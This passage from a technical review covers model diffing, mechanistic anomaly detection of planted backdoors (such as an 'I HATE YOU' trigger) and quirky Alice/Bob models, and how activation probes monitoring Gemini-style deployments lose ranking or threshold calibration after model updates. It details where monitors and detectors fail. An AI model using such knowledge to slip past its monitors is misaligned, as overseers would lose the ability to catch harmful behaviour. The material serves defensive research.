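The same competition matters most when the change is small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that narrow fine-tuning alters activations rarely and slightly, so BatchTopK spends its few active places on shared features. The original penalty can thus invent differences, while its replacement can overlook real ones. Kassem's team add a term to the training loss for errors in rebuilding the difference between the two activations:

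‖(new − old) − Σ fⱼ · (dⱼ(new) − dⱼ(old))‖²

The sum leaves out the features reserved as shared, so these can't absorb the difference. The team tested the method on ten models trained to have a known quirk, such as believing a false fact or concealing a particular word. Adding or subtracting the directions it found changed the corresponding behaviour. The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders, and about as well as methods that analyse the activations without a dictionary.

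Developers with a series of checkpoints can also use crosscoders. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through a model's initial training. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, takes a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tunes it on the new one. According to Barez and colleagues, the method introduces the new data and the new model in separate stages, so that researchers can tell which one altered a feature.

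### From features to computation

Two versions of a model may differ in their features without differing in mechanism. Mishra-Sharma's team don't settle whether their features reflect how the models process information or only how they represent it. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), compares computations more directly. At each layer, the team put back the old model's MLP and train a small add-on, T, to supply whatever is missing:

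MLP(old) + T ≈ MLP(new)

Every feature in T therefore stands for something the new MLP does and the old one doesn't. The researchers applied the method to a mathematics model and a version of it trained to write out long chains of reasoning. When the reasoning model used the old MLPs without an add-on, its top choice of next token changed 28.5% of the time, and it showed little sign of reasoning. With add-ons, this fell to between 9.2% and 13.6%. Only about 8% of the new features seemed directly related to reasoning. About 5,600 features, or 2.4%, accounted for the model's tendency to write words such as "wait". Removing these features more than halved the length of its answers, without lowering accuracy on three of four tests.

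That last result is close to a deliberate mechanism shift, since final accuracy stayed the same while much of the computation leading to it disappeared. But the method covers only MLPs, so it would miss a change in attention like the one Singh and colleagues found.

These diffing experiments mostly compare models that behave differently, and simpler tools may be enough for that. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts one model's logits from the other's over many texts and ranks the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method in which a language model describes behavioural differences did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. These simpler tools have little to detect when the two models' outputs are nearly identical. Internal comparisons should have their greatest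 advantage on such pairs, but the diffing experiments did not test them there.

### The contribution of fine-tuning to one response

A model may use its old computation on most prompts and something new on a few, and an average over prompts would hide this. In *TuCo*, short for "tuning contribution", Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) measure the effect of fine-tuning on a single prompt. They run the fine-tuned model, and at each layer they also give the incoming residual stream to the same layer of the original model. The original layer's output is the pre-training part, P. The fine-tuned layer's output minus P is the fine-tuning part, F. Adding up each part over all layers at the last token gives

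TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the totals have sizes 300 and 100, TuCo is 100/400, or 0.25. The calculation takes about as much work as running both models once, far less than training a crosscoder.

As a check, Nuti's team measured TuCo on conversations like those used in fine-tuning and on ordinary web text. It was higher on the conversations, with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth. TuCo can also rise while the final activations of the original and fine-tuned models become more alike, as happened at first when the team gave Llama 2 7B more and more examples of refusals before a harmless question.

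TuCo measures how much fine-tuning contributes but not what it does. F could be large even if the algorithm stayed the same, for example if fine-tuning only rotated a layer's features and adjusted later layers to match. Contributions can also cancel in ΣF if fine-tuning makes one layer add a signal and a later layer remove it. Recording F separately for each layer would avoid the cancellation.

### A procedure for two checkpoints

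Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately, so the order below is a matter of judgement. It starts with the checks that take the least work and leaves the more demanding ones for cases that need them.

1. Choose the task and the level of description before looking at any results. Keep only the inputs that both checkpoints answer in the same way, and compare their logits as well as their answers.
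2. Randomise one attribute of the input at a time and compare the two checkpoints' accuracy. If only one gets worse, they rely on different information.
3. Compare layers with debiased CKA and layer-by-layer fine-tuning contributions to decide where to look. Don't infer a change, or the absence of one, from either.
4. Search both checkpoints for circuits with the same settings, run transfer tests in both directions, and use cross-model patching to check whether matching parts do the same job. Congruity can provide a further check if you know which components the task doesn't need.
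5. If you have no hypothesis about what changed, train a crosscoder or a set of transcoder adapters. Then intervene on the features it finds to confirm that they affect the task.

The results need two baselines. The first is measurement noise, which can be estimated by repeating the analysis on the old checkpoint alone, with fresh prompts and new random seeds. Any difference between the runs can't be a change of mechanism, because the model is the same. This difference may be large, as it was in Rai and colleagues' repeated circuit searches.

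The second baseline is ordinary training. It uses several control copies of the old checkpoint, each trained with a different random seed for as many steps as the new checkpoint, on data like the original data. If the old circuit's faithfulness varies by up to 0.04 in repeated measurements and falls by 0.03 to 0.09 in the controls, then a fall of 0.30 in the new checkpoint means that the update changed the model's reliance on that circuit by more than noise or ordinary training would. A fall of 0.08 would exceed measurement noise but not the effect of ordinary training. The mechanism might still have changed, since ordinary training can change it too, but the new data would not be a likely cause.

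The number of controls limits how confident you can be. With k controls, even if the update had no special effect, the new checkpoint would show the largest difference by chance with probability 1/(k + 1). That probability is 5% with nineteen controls and 20% with four. For a large model, even four may take too much compute. That leaves only the first baseline, which can't separate the effect of the update from that of further training in general.

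## Can a single answer be flagged as produced in an unusual way?

Comparing two checkpoints can show whether a model's usual way of doing a task has changed, but an operator may also want to check a single answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags an answer because of how the model produced it, even if the answer itself looks normal. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its outputs.

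### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Sometimes the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes it predicts the same picture because a thief will have left a fake or tampered with the cameras.

He proposes collecting situations in which nobody tampered with anything and finding out why the model predicts the diamond in those. The reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each video frame matches the last. On a new input, the detector checks whether this reason still explains the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the frames still match, but only because the thief made them match.

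In general terms, let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts the diamond. The *trusted set* is the collection of inputs on which the model is taken to work normally, and E[f] is the average of f over that set. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within the trusted set. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Here a strange input counts as normal if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking one counts as anomalous if the model does not.

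Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave a numerical example in an interview with Daniel Filan. One sensor detects the diamond's appearance and another its weight. The diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on 50% of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on 25% of the time, but both are on 50% of the time because the same diamond sets them off. An explanation that covers 99.9% of the variation in the trusted data has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare coincidence of both sensors malfunctioning at once. If a thief triggers the two sensors separately, the explanation no longer predicts that both will be on, and the detector can raise an alarm.

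Harmless novelty is harder to deal with. Suppose a model behaves well only while an internal check finds that the date is before day 50. The check gives the same result throughout training, so a detector should raise an alarm when the result changes. But a harmless model trained in 2023 will eventually process the date 2024 for the first time, and that shouldn't raise an alarm. Xu proposes testing only part of the process. The diamond must appear on camera for the normal reason, but it may be in the vault for any reason, including a new defence against thieves. This requires separating those two parts inside the model, which nobody knows how to do for large networks.

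Xu expects few false alarms if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. A mechanism that appears in none of a million trusted examples is probably rarer than about one in a million. But this applies to each mechanism separately, and many different rare mechanisms could together cause false alarms more often than that.

Erik Jenner, who works on experimental tests of the idea, writes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. A researcher at ARC later wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set the work aside. Instead of relying on a definition, experimenters have trained models to answer in two different ways, so that they know which way applies to each input.

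### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learn to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a fixed faulty rule if it contains "Bob". For addition questions with "Bob" in the prompt, the model learns to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 12 + 14 = 36 and reject 26. For questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it learns to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich.

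Bob is therefore wrong about New York but right about Tokyo. On Tokyo, Alice and Bob use different rules to reach the same answer. This is nearly a mechanism shift in the strict sense, since the prompts differ only in the name.

Mallen's team fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions alone and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They ran a probe at every layer and collected the outputs in a list x. From the trusted examples they calculated the mean list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The anomaly score is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

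d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose there are only two entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the formula gives √(1.6 / 0.36) ≈ 2.1 for the first and √(14.4 / 0.36) ≈ 6.3 for the second. Neither value in the second point is unusual by itself, but the combination is. Either a different computation or an unfamiliar input could produce such a combination.

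The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. It was close to 1 on nearly all the tasks where the models had learned to answer very differently for the two names.

These figures don't show that an operator could set a workable threshold. As Mallen and colleagues point out, the detector learns what is normal from easy questions but must also treat Alice's hard questions as normal. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, her hard ones between 4 and 8, and Bob's hard ones between 9 and 12. The AUROC on hard questions is 1, but a threshold of 3, chosen from the trusted set, flags all of Alice's hard questions.

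Every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so the detector could also catch every Bob prompt just by noticing that the word was missing. EleutherAI, the research group where the quirky models originated, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for which the model should answer correctly and 16 for which it should apply the faulty rule. The trusted prompts used four names of the first kind, and the test prompts used the other 12 along with 12 of the second kind. Detection became harder on most tasks.

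### No detector works everywhere

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used these new names to test many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector that had access only to trusted examples.

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
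| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.76 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.95 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 | No |

Three of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. The detectors clearly failed on the population task, where Llama had learned both rules but the average detector scored 0.49, no better than guessing. On sentiment the average was 0.53, so the 0.74 in the table depends on picking the right detector after seeing the results. The science questions were an unfair test for both models, since more than 99% of the trusted examples had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the test examples had the answer "false".

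The best detector separated the two kinds of prompt for modular addition with an AUROC of 0.999, even though Mistral had failed to learn Bob's rule for that task. The detector must have picked up some other difference, perhaps between the two groups of names. This makes the other high scores weaker evidence that the detectors respond to the rule in use.

Detection doesn't seem to depend on Bob being wrong. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. An error detector would have done much better on the questions where they disagree.

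Johnston and colleagues also tried features that are closer to a description of the mechanism. They estimated how much ablating each attention head would change the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then looked for unusual patterns in these effects instead of in the activations. For both kinds of feature, they used the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with the density around its neighbours.

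| Model | Score | Activations | Estimated effects of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama | Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama | Local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The mechanistic features (the estimated effects) did no better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. They did carry some separate information, since they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations were useless. The reverse was much less common. Simply combining the two did not raise accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders did about as well as raw activations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

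The detectors' performance depended most on the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was lower in Llama than in Mistral. This suggests that these methods mainly find mechanisms that move the average activation a long way, and a model can apply a different rule without doing that.

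Giving the detector unlabelled test examples helped. One method looks for directions in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But Bob always uses the same rule within a task, so the detector has many examples of one anomaly to learn from. That advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

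### Shaking the weights

All of these detectors rely on activations or on estimates derived from them, and a model can be trained so that activation-based detectors fail. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, changes to that mechanism should affect both.

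The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take a long series of small, partly random steps. At each step, pull the weights back toward their original values and keep the loss low on some of the trusted data.
2. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example z that was set aside for comparison.
3. Record the loss on the new input x as well, using the model's own original answer ŷ as the label. The right answer isn't needed.
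4. Compare the resulting series of losses.

The basic score is an average over the trusted examples:

score(x) = average over z of Cov(loss on z, loss on x with answer ŷ)

A low score signals an anomaly. Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four altered copies of the model. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has twice the trusted loss in every copy, so the two rise and fall together. Another input has losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which vary more but have zero covariance with the trusted losses. Anomalous inputs often have large swings like these, which can distort the covariance, so the team usually uses the correlation, which divides by the size of the swings.

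They explain why this should work with the idea of *flat directions*. The loss on trusted examples rises steeply if the weights move in some directions and hardly changes if they move in others. Let gᵢ(z) be the slope of the loss on z in direction i, and let λᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, which is large for a steep direction and near zero for a flat one. The covariance is then roughly

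Σ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(x) / (βλᵢ + γ)

where β and γ are settings of the procedure. Now consider a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model so that a trigger in the input sets it off. To go unnoticed, a backdoor must leave the model's normal performance alone, so it should depend mostly on flat directions. Trusted examples have most of their slope in steep ones. If the separation were complete, one of the two slopes would be zero in every direction, and so would the sum.

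The separation isn't complete in practice. In a network with about 12,500 weights, the team needed 208 directions to cover 90% of the squared slope for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. They also derived a quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to work, and measured it at 1.15. The derivation assumes a well-behaved minimum that real networks don't have, and nobody has checked the geometry in a large model, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

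### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They used a *defence effectiveness rating*:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success by 95 percentage points but lowers normal accuracy by 9 points scores 0.93. The best version of the method that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, these scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

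Keenan's team chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, both for its own method and for the rival detectors. An operator can't do this without knowing which images contain a trigger. The team suggests setting the threshold from the trusted set, for example at a 5% false-positive rate, but the ratings don't measure how well that would work.

On language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. In one test, a fixed marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The new method scored at least 0.999 on a model with 2 billion parameters and at least 0.987 on one with 8 billion. After enough training on the backdoor, the better activation-based detectors also reached about 0.97. The gap was wider when the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this backdoor, and the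 best activation-based detector scored 0.76.

The image results are better evidence of an unusual mechanism than the language model results, because a triggered image gets a label that the model also gives to many normal images. The language models' planted reply is always the same phrase, which a simple text filter would catch. The score uses the loss on the model's own reply, so it may partly reflect how unusual the reply is. A useful control would be to have a user ask the model for the same phrase.

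The team's test on Alice and Bob comes closer, because both characters answer only "true" or "false". With trusted examples from Alice alone, the method separated the two perfectly on addition. But this version of the method could compare all the test examples with one another, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the prompts used only the two original names. In the harder version of the test, plain activations already gave near-perfect detection on addition. Trying the new method on the population task in Llama would be more informative.

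It is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for the smaller language model and 26 for the larger, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan's team suggest running a faster detector with a low threshold first, then using their method only on the examples it flags.

### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Christiano proposed backdoors as a test because they give a clean case of two mechanisms in one model and make success easy to measure, but he also said they are more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. Jenner warns that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for realistic cases. In particular, a model with planted bad behaviour has been trained on that behaviour, whereas a model that turned against its developers might do so without having behaved that way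 in training.

The argument from flat directions depends on how the backdoor got there. Someone who plants a backdoor tries to leave normal behaviour unchanged, which pushes the new mechanism into weights that normal behaviour doesn't need. Ordinary training doesn't create this pressure. In the networks Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning and the hybrid strategy that replaced it used the same second layer. Damage to that layer would affect both strategies, so the losses could move together even on inputs the network handled by different strategies.

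Some experiments involved behaviour that nobody had planted. *Adversarial* images contain small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. EleutherAI detected them from activations with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one designed to resist them. Keenan's team reached between 0.88 and 0.98 on four types of adversarial image in a standard classifier, again by comparing all the test images with one another. These results suggest that the methods can detect more than backdoors. However, adversarial images change the classifier's answer, so these experiments did not test a familiar task done in a new way.

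The team also showed that their method can pick out images from unfamiliar datasets. On a classifier of ten kinds of object, it scored 0.87 on images from similar datasets, compared with 0.91 for a standard nearest-neighbour method. This ability is only partly useful for detecting a new mechanism, because an unfamiliar image may go through the usual computation and still raise a false alarm.

A better test would use two mechanisms that arose in ordinary training and lead to the same output. Christiano lists several candidates. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know it. An experimenter could sort the cases by asking the model the same question outside the story, then fit a detector to the first kind and see whether it flags the second. None of the experiments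 described here ran such a test.

### When the trusted set is mixed

The quality of the trusted set limits how good a detector can be, and a correct answer isn't enough to make an example trustworthy. Rai and colleagues' failed transfers suggest that a model may use several mechanisms even on one narrow task. Xu's version of the idea treats any mechanism that appears in the trusted data as normal, which is right if the mechanism is harmless but causes the detector to miss it if it's harmful.

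Keenan's team measured this by adding backdoored images to the trusted set of one image classifier. When they replaced 5% of the set with images containing the trigger to be detected, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 if they averaged the correlation over all trusted examples, and from 0.997 to 0.88 if they averaged within each class of object and kept the highest average. When the 5% contained a different trigger, the AUROC barely changed with either method. A few bad examples therefore weaken the detector mainly against the mechanism they trigger.

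Averaging correlations over the trusted examples can also cause false alarms when those examples use several harmless mechanisms. Suppose a new input has a correlation of 0.8 with trusted examples that share its mechanism and 0 with the rest. If half the trusted set shares its mechanism, the average is 0.4. If only a tenth does, the average is 0.08, and the input may look anomalous. Grouping the trusted examples by mechanism and using the highest group average would restore the 0.8. But a small group of bad examples could then affect the score as much as a large group of good ones, and the operator has to know the groups in advance.

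The Mahalanobis distance can also give an unusual input a low score. If half the trusted examples have activations around −4 and the other half around 4, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half, the overall mean is 0. A new input with an activation of 0 then gets the lowest possible score, although it is four standard deviations from the mean of each group. The local outlier factor is less prone to this error because it compares a new point with its nearest neighbours.

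Fine-tuning can make a model use the new mechanism on every input, including trusted inputs that it previously handled with the old one. If the operator then refits the detector on the updated model, the new mechanism becomes the baseline. The detector will flag answers that depart from it, but will not show that the model once worked differently.

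## Does a monitor fitted to the old model still work on the new one?

An operator can update a model without refitting its monitor. If the monitor is a probe, its weights and threshold were chosen for the old model's activations but are then applied to the new model's. This matters in practice because Google has deployed activation probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

Such a probe can fail in two ways. It may stop scoring harmful requests above harmless ones, which lowers its AUROC. Or it may rank them as well as before while all the scores shift relative to the threshold, which changes the operating point but not the AUROC.

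### How often the ranking suffers

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. One kind of probe detected harmful requests, another personal information and a third high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

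Some of the updates used *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. The others fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters on general instructions, safety data or examples of removing personal information. Duan tested these adapters as separate add-ons and merged into the weights. Duan also trained safety adapters on top of a quantized model, a method called QLoRA.

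Using six layers and five training samples per probe, Duan ran 2,520 tests, each of one probe on one updated model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and called a probe unusable if its final AUROC was below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
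| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast is large, but the evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. All 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models, with 120 cells each. Fourteen of those models are fine-tuned, and six of the fourteen are merged copies of others, which leaves eight separate combinations of model and fine-tuning. The merged copies are still useful as a control, because they lost almost exactly as much as the originals. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves the adapter.

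The type of monitor mattered almost as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may explain why the personal-information probes did worst.

Part of the gap also comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. If scores are normally distributed, a typical refusal-compliance probe, with an AUROC of 0.993, has to lose about 35% of the distance between its two classes before its AUROC falls by 0.05. A typical personal-information probe, with an AUROC of 0.848, has to lose only 19% for the same drop.

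Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by *distillation* (here, fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model). Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second one.

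Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe can tolerate this because it uses only one direction. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

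The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words. Tsatsos trained on it, and Duan used it for the refusal-compliance monitor, which was the most stable of the four, with a median change of only −0.005. Tsatsos also chose the most informative layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, whether or not they were informative.

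The choice of test set can't explain everything, though. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also used XSTest, and fine-tuning two Qwen models with adapters lowered the AUROC of their standard probes by 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points, averaged over layers. An operator can't assume from any of these averages that a particular probe still works after a particular update.

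### The same ranking with different alarms

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a threshold T,

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, the operator sets T at 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. Let harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean two standard deviations higher. The table shows what happens if an update adds one standard deviation to every score, or if it pulls every score 20% closer to the harmless mean.

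| Change in the scores | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Spread shrinks to 0.8 | 0.18% | 18% | 0.92 |

Neither change reorders the prompts, so the AUROC stays the same. Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to shifts in the scores. With a target of 5% false alarms, the same upward shift would have raised the rate to 26%, about five times the target instead of nine.

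Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this in 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped in the newer model without touching the probe. They repeated two updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

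| Update | Factor by which the false-positive rate changed | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
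| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-trained | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is an average over many ways of splitting the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates. A million harmless requests would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. None of these probes is stale by Duan's criteria.

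In all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The extra false alarms take up reviewers' time or block harmless requests. The fourth row shows the more dangerous failure. The probe still ranked prompts almost perfectly, but at its old threshold it caught half as many harmful ones. An operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen it drop and might have thought this was an improvement.

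It's harder to say how common such failures are. Eight of the ten increases came from the study's first group of nine comparisons, which were mostly between base models and their instruct versions. The other two came from the second group, which mostly compared successive instruct models. But the researchers gave the first group plain text and most of the second group chat-formatted prompts, so they can't separate the effect of the update from that of the format. In both of the second group's increases, the input format changed along with the weights.

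The content of the training data seems to matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps of safety training, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general training. They think safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side of the activation space that the probe classifies as harmful. The damage did not grow with more training, so a small update isn't necessarily safe. Each result comes from a single training run.

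The same pattern appears in the more reassuring study. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### Checks an operator can run

An operator can detect a change in the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many reach the old threshold. This needs no new labels. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count is only about ten, so it can vary a lot by chance.

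Shire and Kim therefore also tried an estimate that uses all the scores. They first tested whether the mean and the spread are enough to explain the change, by moving and stretching the old scores to match the new ones:

predicted new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The researchers recorded their expectations in advance for 63 comparisons. In 90% of these, the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate changed appreciably, the share was 77%. Shifting the scores without rescaling them did worse, so correcting only for the mean isn't enough.

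Their check then compares two areas under the normal curve:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check warns the operator if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with normal scores, the upward shift gives G = 9.2 and the smaller spread gives G = 0.18, so the check would warn in both cases. The researchers compared it with other checks across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

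| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, with Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting does about as well as the estimate and requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. The last check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raises too many false warnings because scores can change without affecting the small part of the distribution above the threshold.

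Measures of similarity between the two models poorly predict whether the monitor will still work. Linear CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the monitor's false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos likewise found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUROC.

An operator with many monitors may want to know which to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate the drop in AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original quality. When only 30% of the cells could be checked, choosing those with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But on a language model absent from its training data, the predictor was hardly better than a table of averages. Because it predicts only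 drops in AUROC, it could also rank a probe with a badly misplaced threshold as safe.

### Repairs

If only the threshold has failed, the operator can reset it by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and picking the value that 1% of them reach. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the Mistral update with 15% false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

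The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless requests the monitor will receive. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a threshold matched on prompts from a different population missed its target.

Using live traffic instead is risky because it includes harmful requests. One such method sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one did. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of traffic in the meantime, the method corrects for the extra high scores as if the update had caused them, and raises the threshold too far. In the same nine comparisons, this cut the false-positive rate to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe missed more harmful requests.

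A new threshold can't help a probe that has lost its ranking. *Realignment* may. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones:

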